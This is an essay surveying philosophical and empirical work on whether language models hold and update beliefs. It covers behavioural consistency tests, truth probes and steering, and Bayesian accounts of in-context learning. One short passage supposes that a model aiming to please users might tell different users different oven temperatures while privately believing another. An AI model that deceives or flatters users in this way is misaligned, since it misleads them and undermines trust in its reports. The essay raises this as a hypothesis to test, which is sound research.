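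For each case the model answered 16 separate prompts. In three, it estimated how likely the unknown fact was, once as a number, once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once by choosing a range. In the other thirteen, it made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these thirteen let the model choose how high the probability had to be, and the other twelve set that threshold in one of three equivalent ways. For example, a prompt might include a rule to screen if the chance of disease is at least 20%, a statement that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not. If p is the probability of illness, the bet is worth 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above 20%.

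If the model acts on a belief about the patient, a single number should be able to predict all sixteen answers. Smolin and Wilder call this number z and interpret it as a degree of belief between 0 and 1. They can't observe it, so they infer it from the answers. For each yes-or-no question they assume that

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

where a = 1 means that the model says yes, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The number α reflects how readily the model says yes to that question, and β reflects how sharply its answer depends on z. They require β to be positive, so a higher z always makes a yes more likely. Without restrictions like this the test would be empty, because a single number with enough decimal places could encode any set of answers.

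Without the logarithms, the odds of a yes equal e^α times the odds of z raised to the power β. In an invented case where the question is whether to screen a patient, e^α is 16 and β is 2. If z is 0.2, the odds of z are 1:4. Squaring gives 1:16, and multiplying by 16 gives 1:1, so the model should recommend screening half the time. For a second patient with a z of one third, the odds of z are 1:2 and the result is 4:1, so the model should recommend screening 80% of the time. If e^α were 256 and β were 4, the halfway point would still be 0.2, but the second patient's figure would rise to 94%, so the model would be closer to applying a fixed cut-off.

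Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. For cases they had set aside, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions alone and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They tested nine models: Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

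For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. They accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in these models' answers. Weaker models scored much lower, roughly in line with a general index of capability. Replacing z with two numbers, or allowing more flexible curves, barely changed the predictions.

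A good fit could still come from learning each question's quirks separately. To check this, Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all the decisions with a stated standard, and compared z with that standard. They fitted the equation on two of the three framings and tested it on the third, then did the same with domains, and then with both at once. For the most capable models the ranking stayed close to perfect, and the predictions explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. For weaker models they became much less accurate. (The framings and domains were new to the equation, and not necessarily to the models.)

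When the best models were simply asked for a probability, their answer had over 90% of the predictive performance of all their answers combined. Stated probabilities predicted less well in weak models, which also showed framing effects. These models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent threshold. People behave similarly, and someone who declines such a bet may simply dislike losing. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief too, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities.

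They also checked whether z, the model's supposed belief, left anything out. If the patients the model chose to screen were ill more often than other patients with the same z, the model would be using information missing from z. This effect was small in capable models.

These tests measure coherence, not accuracy. A model that was badly wrong about kidney disease could pass, and should, since false beliefs are still beliefs. But a simple risk calculator would also pass if it computed a probability from the patient's age and blood pressure and compared it with the stated standard. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. But the sceptic can no longer argue, at least on questions like these, that capable models' answers are too inconsistent for talk of belief to be useful.

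### Whose belief the number describes

Regenerating a reply can produce a different answer, as in the game of twenty questions. Smolin and Wilder used this to find out how far a belief belongs to a model and how far to one conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking them for a number. After each piece of reasoning, they sampled five separate answers about how probable the unknown was, for a total of 750 answers per model in each domain. About half of the variation among the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had already written.

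In a second experiment, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all sixteen questions after each one. They then predicted the decisions from the likelihood answers, and the likelihood answers from the decisions. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning. But answers that followed different reasoning about the same case usually still had some predictive value.

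An interpretationist should start from what the model tends to believe when predicting how it will behave in a new conversation. If the model has already argued itself into suspecting a player, she should use the belief it holds in that conversation to predict the rest of it.

A more deflationary explanation is that the later answers all had the earlier reasoning in their context, and a paragraph that makes a player sound guilty may raise every answer after it, whoever wrote it. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a model settling on a view. To an interpretationist, the difference matters only if it affects later behaviour, for instance if the model defends its own reasoning more firmly than a stranger's.

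### Thermostats

If successful prediction is enough for belief, far too many things may count as believers. Dennett's example was the lectern he was speaking from, which behaves as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He ruled it out because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs to match, so attributing them doesn't help us predict anything. A thermostat is harder to rule out on these grounds, because it turns off the boiler when, as one might say, it believes the room is warm enough.

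Dennett counts a thermostat as a believer, but only at the very bottom of a scale. He says it can hardly have beliefs about heat in particular, because the same device with different attachments could control the water level in a tank. Suppose it could also see people shivering, hear, know enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy fuel for the boiler. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do, and makes it more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of this room. He thinks there is no point between thermostat and person where real belief suddenly begins.

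Jonathan Bennett opposes attributing beliefs to a thermostat. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations* he points out that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and that this one physical rule covers everything its supposed beliefs explain. When a single physical account explains the same behaviour, he argues, the account in terms of beliefs is false. Lederman and Mahowald set a standard with a similar effect. They require the hypothesis that a system has beliefs to be sufficiently simpler than its rivals and to predict accurately across many circumstances that might have arisen.

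By either standard, a model that only recites "450" has no belief about cakes, because a one-line rule explains what it does. A model that also uses the figure in code, safety rules and a budget can't be explained by such a simple rule. The kidney calculator fails both standards, as the thermostat does, because its formula explains everything it does. The capable language models are harder to dismiss because they worked from ordinary prose in three unrelated domains.

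### A machine made of stored answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in that time, and a very large team has listed all those in which one party's replies are sensible. The team might model the replies on those of a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence in that string. After the person's next remark, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

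Such a machine would appear to update. If a user told it that cakes bake at 450 °F, it would switch to strings in which Aunt Bertha has just heard this, and its later remarks would fit whether she accepted or rejected it. Yet Block thought that it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that all of his brilliant moves are really theirs. Block was attacking behaviourist accounts of intelligence, but his example is also a problem for any view on which the right behaviour is enough for belief. He claimed only that some ways of producing the behaviour rule out intelligence, and he didn't think that a believer must work as people do.

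An interpretationist can reply that nobody could build Block's machine. If a person could type just 1,000 different things at each turn, a thirty-turn conversation could go 10⁹⁰ ways, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett made a related point without mentioning Block. He argued that a brain is finite, compact and quick, yet can learn new behaviour almost without limit, so it must represent the world economically. If so, rich behaviour is good evidence that a system is well organised inside. But Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle, because he is asking what intelligence consists of. An interpretationist must therefore either say that the machine would have beliefs, or add a condition about what goes on inside it and give up part of her view.

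Experiments are needed to find out how much real models rely on stored answers. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its training games began with only three of the four possible opening moves, but it played equally well after the fourth. They also describe a network trained on modular addition, the kind people do with hours on a clock. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones, but with further training it learned a general method. Researchers trained both networks for these experiments, so the results show that such networks can go beyond memory, but not how often a commercial chatbot does.

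### Steady answers in unsteady conversations

Smolin and Wilder asked for different things in the sixteen prompts of their test, but they gave the same facts about the case in every prompt and never argued with the model. A model could pass the test and still change its estimate as soon as a user insisted that the patient was healthy. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this sensitivity to prompts as "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies.

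One possibility is that each conversation produces a separate agent, much as Chalmers proposes, so that only the behaviour within one conversation has to be consistent. The branching results give this some support. But if separate agents are posited too freely, no evidence could count against this view of belief, because any contradiction could be explained as a disagreement between two believers. Goldstein and Lederman's rule against dividing a system more finely than necessary limits how often this explanation can be used.

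The other reply is that the model has one steady goal, such as pleasing its user, and that its statements vary while its beliefs do not. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that unstable answers would then be evidence of lying. On this view, a model that privately believes the correct figure is 350 °F should tell one user 450 and another 350, but use 350 for both in places where neither is likely to look. If the hidden figure also changes with the user, that would be evidence against a constant belief.

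Dennett would allow for a third possibility, that there is no fact about exactly what the model believes. He thought this was true of people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, in cases where the intentional stance doesn't settle what they believe. It might also be true of a model whose words and code pointed to 450 °F on some occasions and 350 °F on others, with no pattern that anyone could find. Someone who thinks that a belief is a state inside the model would say that this model may well have a definite belief about cakes, and would look for it in the activations.

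## The view that a belief is an internal state doing a certain job

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that a belief is a state inside the believer. On their view, a model believes that cakes bake at 350 °F if something inside it represents the claim as true and its reasoning and answers depend on that representation. Sensible behaviour is not enough, because Block's machine could chat about ovens for an hour just by looking up stored replies, with nothing in it that represents an oven's temperature.

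This view makes it harder to establish that a model has updated a belief. If a user says 450 °F and the model starts to answer "450", its belief has changed only if the internal state has changed too. If that state still represents 350 °F as true, the model has kept its old belief and has accepted the new figure for the conversation or complied with the user.

This view is based on functionalism, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes as the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its role in a larger system. To determine whether a model has beliefs, someone still has to say what role a belief plays and check whether the model has a state that plays it.

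### How a probe reads an activation

Researchers usually search for such a state with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and feed them to the model one at a time. For each statement, the probe's only input is the last word's activations at a late layer. Researchers use the last word because only it has received information from all the others.

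A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of the probe's weights and b is the constant. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

A real h contains thousands of numbers, but suppose it has two, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0. If the Tripoli sentence produces h = (1.5, 1), the total is 2 and the score is 0.88. If the Rome sentence produces h = (0.2, 1.4), the total is −1 and the score is 0.27. The weights define a direction, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the score.

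If a probe gave high scores to new true statements and low scores to new false ones, that would show that the activations carry easily extracted information that correlates with truth, but not that the model uses it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates the difference with a man who forecasts share prices using only his uncle's advice. The uncle is always wrong, so the man reverses the advice and forecasts well. His forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle still buys shares based on what he himself believes. A probe is likewise trained to be accurate, whether or not the model uses the information.

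### What the early probes had learned

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained truth probes on 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, and the probes did fairly well. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30b, a 2023 Meta model, using small neural networks as probes rather than linear ones. Probes trained on the other subjects correctly classified 81 to 83% of the statements about science, depending on the layer.

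Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the science statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" but was otherwise as good as before would have scored about 18%, so negation somewhat affected these probes, but far too little. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–60%.

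Another early method did without labels. Burns and colleagues (2022) gave a probe pairs of statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trained it to make its two scores, p₊ and p₋, behave like the probabilities of a claim and its negation. For each pair, training tried to reduce

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is large when the scores don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80% on many datasets, but only 62.1% for GPT-J, the only model they tested that has the design most chatbots now use.

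When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations, its accuracy was between 50 and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. Yet the probes satisfied the formula very well, because they had learned to detect the word "not", which is enough to make the scores for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one.

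The formula also can't recover a model's credences. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1 but incur a penalty of 0.16 from the second term, while 0.99 and 0.01 incur only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty even if the model is unsure. Levinstein and Herrmann suggested prompts about chance as one way to train a probe to recover credences. If a prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, a probe can be trained on "The ball drawn is purple" with 0.4 as the correct answer.

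### Four criteria for a belief

In a later paper, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

The accuracy criterion applies to questions on which the model should have true beliefs. A representation passes if it marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false, and fails if its values don't separate true sentences from false ones. Researchers can't test accuracy on "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" because there is no agreed answer. A model can still have false beliefs under this criterion. Someone interpreting a stranger's language must assume the stranger is right about whether there are chairs in the room, but can then discover that he is wrong about physics.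 Similarly, a probe that works on ordinary facts could later reveal that a model believes the 450 °F claim.

Coherence requires the representation to follow logic and the rules of probability, and to stay the same when a claim is reworded. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and it should also handle conjunctions such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A representation that gave a probability of 0.9 to "cakes bake at 450 °F" and 0.8 to "cakes do not bake at 450 °F" would fail, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1.

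A representation is uniform if researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject. A probe trained to detect truth in statements about cities should then also work on statements about plants. It would be useless there if the direction representing truth in the activations for plants were nearly at right angles to the one for cities. Herrmann and Levinstein had some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction seemed to differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

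Uniformity is the easiest of the four conditions to dispute. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because researchers would struggle to find and use a scattered representation, and they expect better instruments to make it easier to satisfy. But a model's beliefs should not depend on how good our instruments are. Herrmann and Levinstein also allow that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though no single internal representation of them. It is better to treat uniformity as a condition for measuring beliefs than for having them.

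Use means that the model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, when it works out what to write. Suppose a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that the probe classifies "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it offers at least some protection, the representation passes this test. If the model still recommends the umbrella because it keeps people dry, the probe has probably found something the model doesn't use.

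### Changing the activations by hand

The umbrella case is imaginary, but researchers can make this kind of change, which they call steering. Subtracting w from the Tripoli activation in the two-number probe above turns (1.5, 1) into (−0.5, 2), and the score drops from 0.88 to 0.05. The model then continues computing from the altered numbers. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether a statement was true or false, switched the supposed truth value inside the model, and measured how the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" changed.

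Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to language models. They used linear probes, with controls, on the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, and on single attention heads, the parallel units that move information between words. (A common control is to train the same probe on shuffled labels, which shows how much it can learn without any help from the model.)

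Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that stayed consistent across subjects, which suggests that narrow training data partly caused the early failures. But a probe trained on many subjects also needs to generalise less. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard think the results fit some standard accounts of belief, including what they call minimal functionalism.

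The early failures no longer show that truth is absent from a model's activations. Coherence remains the weak point, and it matters a lot for updating, because a model that took in "cakes bake at 450 °F" but kept "cakes bake at 350 °F" marked as true would have added a claim without revising its view.

### From representing to believing

Even a representation that a model uses might not amount to a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are confident that models represent the world but unsure whether they have such dispositions.

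Their main example of representation is a model that learned Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. Li and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each of the board's 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. This result satisfies theories on which a state represents something by carrying information about it.

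But the model might have stored only the list of moves, while the probes learned the rules during their own training and used them to work out the board from that list. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations so that they represented a square as a different colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when those moves were illegal on the real one. The representation therefore had causal power, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor also required of beliefs.

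Fodor also held that representations should combine as they do in ordinary reasoning. In 2025 researchers traced the steps inside Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it answered some questions by combining facts it had stored separately. Other theories require the relations between representations to match the relations between the things they represent. GPT-3 was trained only on text, but after a few examples matching shades of red to numerical colour codes, it could predict which codes went with blue.

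According to other theories, a state represents whatever evolution selected it to detect. A toad's visual states represent small, dark, moving things because toads that had those states caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein think training plays the same role for a model, since it keeps the weights that reduce errors. They see no reason why it should matter that training adjusts weights deliberately while mutation is random.

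Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the objection that a model that has only read about ovens cannot represent one. They argue that ovens caused people to write the text, so there is a causal chain from ovens to the model. They also question whether representation requires such a direct chain. A barometer represents a coming storm although neither causes the other; a fall in air pressure causes both. Many models also now take in images as well as text.

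Another line of work bears on the complaint that a model's states are only about which word comes next. Imagine a machine that prints zeros and ones as it moves between hidden states. In two of these states, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the symbol after that is always 0 from the first state and always 1 from the second. A system would not need to tell these two states apart to predict only the next symbol. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained models on the output of hidden processes and found that their activations encoded how likely each hidden state was, along with information about the future beyond the next symbol.

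*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends this to off-the-shelf language models whose only exposure to the process was in their prompts. After at least 15,000 symbols, linear probes trained on 1,000 positions in a sequence could read these probabilities at other positions. The comparison with next-symbol prediction included a process for which the two kinds of information are equivalent, and the test correctly found nothing extra there. These are clearer cases of an internal state tracking evidence than the results about cakes, because the right probabilities are known at every step. They are also much simpler, and a probability about a hidden process that prints symbols is quite different from a belief about ovens.

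Goldstein and Levinstein also report failures. A model that did well on navigation tasks had a poor internal map of the city. Some models that learned "A is B" could not work out "B is A". The Othello model may choose its moves using thousands of separate rules of thumb in addition to its internal representation of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations exist but are very complex and depend heavily on context. Representation also comes in degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner might slightly meet some of their conditions, and they think language models meet them much more fully.

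They consider dispositions to act under both interpretationist and representationalist theories of belief. The crucial question for them is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them. They find models' behavior in games suggestive because it looks like planning, but they don't think the data settles the matter. On their account, a model could represent cakes as baking at 450 °F without believing it, if nothing it did with the figure served a stable goal.

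### Truth or common opinion

Accurate probes may be detecting a property that usually accompanies truth, rather than truth itself. Levinstein and Herrmann list candidates such as "true and commonly believed", "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X". Researchers can only train probes on statements whose answers are settled, and for those statements these properties nearly coincide. Labeling errors make this problem worse. In Azaria and Mitchell's data, "Humans have five senses" is labeled true. Many people learn this at school, but it isn't clearly right, so a probe that tracked textbooks would have been scored as correct.

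Researchers can reply by testing sentences on which truth and common opinion differ, such as popular misconceptions. If the probe's output matches the facts, it isn't just detecting common opinion. But it might still be detecting expert opinion, and no list of agreed facts can separate expert opinion from truth, because we rely on experts to know what to put on the list.

I think this leftover doubt matters less than it seems to.

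A person who learns chemistry from textbooks still believes it, on the textbooks' authority. If a model's internal state follows expert opinion and also guides its code, advice and estimates, that state does much the same job as her belief.

The problem is more serious when the claim is in a prompt. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) found that twelve language models had internal representations of what they and others believed, though changes in the prompt easily disrupted these representations. So when a user writes that her friend bakes cakes at 450 °F, a probe's score for the claim that this is the right temperature may rise because the model represents the friend's opinion, or because it is treating the claim as true within the conversation, as it would in a story.

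Changing the prompt can distinguish some of these explanations. If "my friend wrongly thinks that cakes bake at 450 °F" raises the score as much as "my friend, a baker, says that cakes bake at 450 °F", the probe is responding to the mention of the claim or to the friend's opinion. If only the second prompt raises the score, those explanations are less likely. The story explanation is still possible, because a story can also contain a reliable baker. To test it, researchers would have to ask the model for something outside the story, such as code for a real oven, and check whether the same internal state affects the answer.

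### Influence without belief

Steering has a similar weakness. A direction that makes a model output "True" more often might represent truth, but it might also represent agreement, confidence or a bias toward the word "True". Changing any of these would change the answers in a true-or-false test. Large changes to the activations can also damage the model, so a drop in performance is weak evidence about what the direction represents.

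Better experiments can deal with much of this. Researchers can ask both whether a statement is true and whether it is false. A model steered towards agreement would answer yes both times, while a model steered towards believing the statement should answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Researchers can also steer the model equally hard in random directions to see how much effect damage has by itself. The umbrella example is useful because the predicted mistake is specific. A damaged model might recommend the apple, but one that had lost only its belief about umbrellas should recommend the newspaper.

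Researchers often assign a job to an attention head when removing it harms some behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its activation repairs the harm. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) also tested whether the same activation could carry the computation into a different prompt. The study used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that a head could pass all three of the usual tests and fail this one. The study was not about belief, but a belief about oven temperature should be available for a recipe, a safety manual and a budget, so an internal state that works in only one prompt is a poor candidate for a belief.

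Functionalists count a model's internal state as a belief if it tracks truth, fits with the model's other states, works across subjects and shapes the model's answers as a belief would, because that is all they mean by the word. A sceptic can still say that no amount of influence on the answers amounts to believing. Someone who thinks belief also requires a feeling of conviction will disagree with the functionalists too, and probing the model's internal states can't settle the question for them.

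The interpretationist has a different worry, which is that people attributed beliefs to each other successfully for thousands of years without looking inside anyone's head. If a model used 350 °F correctly in every task and researchers found no single state responsible, she would still say the model believed the figure. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require an internal representation of truth, and they look for one largely for practical reasons.

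### When the state changes

A model's activations exist only while it is computing, so a belief about oven temperatures that lasts between conversations must be the weights' capacity to produce the right activations when the subject comes up. People's beliefs also last while they are thinking about something else. A prompt can change the activations for one conversation, and training can change the capacity.

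To test the cake claim, researchers would need to measure the model's internal states before and after it receives the claim. They would check whether the state for 450 °F had moved towards true and the state for 350 °F towards false, and then whether steering those states back restored the old answers and the old oven code. A change in the model's answers without a change in these states would point to compliance or acceptance. If the states changed but the model kept saying 350 °F, it would have updated in a way that studying its answers alone could not detect.

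Herrmann and Levinstein apply their criteria to a model at a single moment and leave open how its beliefs at different times should relate. They suggest that some beliefs should stay stable when new information arrives within a conversation, but they hesitate to require this while training is changing the weights. They note that the best-known standard for changing beliefs is the Bayesian one.

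## The view that reading a prompt is Bayesian updating

Some researchers think language models follow Bayes' rule, at least roughly, whenever they read a prompt. On their view, a model needs no separate ability to update its beliefs, because it has learned to predict text, and predicting a new passage well requires working out what the words so far are evidence for.

### A guess about the text

Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that a language model implicitly does Bayesian updating when it reads a prompt. On this view, the model learns in training what tends to follow in many kinds of text. A new prompt could be any of several kinds. The model gives more probability to the kinds that best fit the prompt's words, and it uses these updated probabilities to predict what comes next.

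Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put the idea in a formula. Let x be the context, y a possible output and c a hypothesis about the text, which they call a concept. For a list of separate hypotheses,

p(y | x) = sum over all c of p(y | c) × p(c | x)

The probability of an output is an average of its probabilities under the different hypotheses, weighted by p(c | x), the probability of each hypothesis c given the text x. These weights change as the model reads.

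Suppose a model reads in a text about baking that cakes bake at 450 °F, and it has three hypotheses about the text.

| Kind of text | Probability before | Chance of such a sentence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate, ordinary cookbook | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| A story about a careless baker | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| An accurate report that 450 °F is right | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

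Each entry in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of those products. If the text mentions the temperature again, the second and third hypotheses both predict 450, so 450 has a probability of about 0.85. But the claim is true only under the third hypothesis, which has a probability of 0.17.

This model has followed Bayes' rule exactly, but it updated its estimate of what kind of text it was reading, not of whether the claim was true. Someone who saw only its output would think that it had become fairly sure of the claim. Shanahan and colleagues describe much the same thing as a superposition of characters, and they don't call it belief. Both kinds of updating often lead to the same output, because a model that takes a prompt for an accurate manual will predict what an accurate manual would say. The outputs can differ in fiction, in lists of common errors,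 and when a user wants to hear agreement.

Every language model is also Bayesian in a trivial sense. Its probabilities for successive tokens multiply into a probability for any whole text, and each prediction is a conditional probability from that one distribution. This is also true of an untrained model that prints gibberish. The claim that reading a prompt is Bayesian updating is only interesting if the hypotheses are ones we could recognise and the evidence shifts their probabilities by sensible amounts.

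### Learning a reversed code

Bigelow and colleagues tried to measure the amounts. In one of their tasks, the prompt contains sentences of financial news labeled "positive", "neutral" or "negative", but the labels have swapped meanings, so a sentence about rising profits might be labeled "negative". After enough examples, the model starts to use the labels in the new way. It has only learned which code the text uses, so it would be odd to say that it now thinks rising profits are bad news.

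Call the hypothesis that the labels are swapped c, and the hypothesis that they have their usual meanings c′. In logarithms, Bayes' rule turns from a multiplication into an addition:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the log prior odds, a fixed number b that measures how strongly the model favors c over c′ before it sees any examples. The second term is the evidence from the examples, which grows in proportion to their number, N, if every example fits c, conflicts with c′, and counts equally.

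Earlier studies had found that each further example helps a model less than the one before, following a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the nth example contribute in proportion to n to the power −α, where α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up N such contributions gives roughly a constant, γ, times N to the power 1 − α:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

The credence is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). Suppose b is −4, α is 0.5 and γ is 1, so that the evidence equals the square root of N. With no examples, the credence in swapped labels is 0.02. After 4 examples, the log odds are −4 + 2 = −2 and the credence is 0.12. After 16 examples, the log odds are 0 and the credence is 0.5. After 36, the log odds are 2 and the credence is 0.88. A graph of the credence against the square root of N is S-shaped, so the first few examples can seem to have no effect before the model's answers change quite suddenly.

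Steering enters the same sum. Bigelow and colleagues subtract a model's average activations on one kind of example from its average on a contrasting kind, and add m times the difference to the activations while the model works. If the model represents the concept along a straight line, this adds a fixed amount to the log odds, whatever the prompt:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

In the invented case, steering that adds 2 to the log odds would move the halfway point from 16 examples to 4, and steering that subtracts 2 would move it to 36. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that examples supply evidence and that steering changes the prior. The equation alone doesn't establish this, because a constant added to the log odds could equally represent a fixed amount of extra evidence. Bigelow and colleagues call the constant a prior because it doesn't depend on what the prompt contains.

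They tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and also on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all from 2024. In the five main tasks, the context held up to 128 yes-or-no answers that a particular kind of person would give, such as someone who thinks life has no meaning. On data left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.96 for the swapped labels, which took many more examples to learn. It was also 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B, although that model picked up the pattern after only a few examples.

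These figures are impressive, but they are better evidence for the formula than for Bayes' rule. The data left out of the fitting came from the same tasks at other steering strengths, and the formula has four adjustable numbers (a, b, γ and α). Mechanisms other than Bayesian updating could also produce an S-shaped curve. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many answers, so the formula may not describe any single conversation well. Very strong steering broke the pattern by pushing answers towards 50:50, and steering had no clear effect in one further model, Phi-4-mini.

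The discount on additional examples is a bigger problem for the Bayesian reading. Bayes' rule gives equally informative, independent examples equal weight, so 16 of them should carry four times the evidence of 4. With α at 0.5, they carry only twice as much. A discount would be right if the examples partly repeated each other, as copies of one report do, but Bigelow and colleagues chose their discount to match how models had behaved in earlier work. The models therefore behave as if they use the right form of rule but give each additional example less weight.

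### Flips that nobody tossed

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes instead looked for a test that any Bayesian must pass. The test applies to data whose order carries no information, such as flips of one coin.

Suppose a coin has come up heads in 3 of 4 flips. For someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the next flip is heads as the number of heads plus 1, divided by the number of flips plus 2. Here that is 4/6, or about 0.67.

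Now let her imagine the fifth flip before predicting the sixth. She imagines heads with probability 2/3, and her prediction would then rise to 5/7. She imagines tails with probability 1/3, and it would fall to 4/7. Her average prediction is

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3

which is where she started. This is the martingale property. It has to hold because she made the fifth flip up, and an invented flip can't teach her anything about the coin.

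A model could lack this property. If its probability of heads were 0.8 after inventing heads and 0.6 after inventing tails, the average would be 0.73, and the model would have become more confident of heads by reading its own inventions. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination". In their example, a drug company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a model to fill in the rest before deciding whether to stop the trial. Without the property, the answer may depend on which missing patient the model fills in first.

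Researchers gave models 50 coin flips, had them continue the list, and compared the continuations with those of a true Bayesian. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some tests, GPT-4. When the models added 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When they added 100, failures became more common. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

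Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but they accept that a model could only approximate Bayes' rule and that small errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Failures on long lists are therefore weaker evidence against the Bayesian view than failures on short ones.

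The test also assumes that the reader believes the flips are real. A model's training data includes many lists of heads and tails that people made up, and people who invent such lists tend to avoid long runs. A reader who suspected that the flips were invented could expect their order to matter, and could then fail the test while following Bayes' rule. So a model that fails isn't updating as a good Bayesian would on flips of a real coin, but it may still be updating correctly on text that someone could have made up.

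### The size of the step

Imran and colleagues proposed a way to check a model against its own probabilities in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). For two rival claims c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, they compute

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

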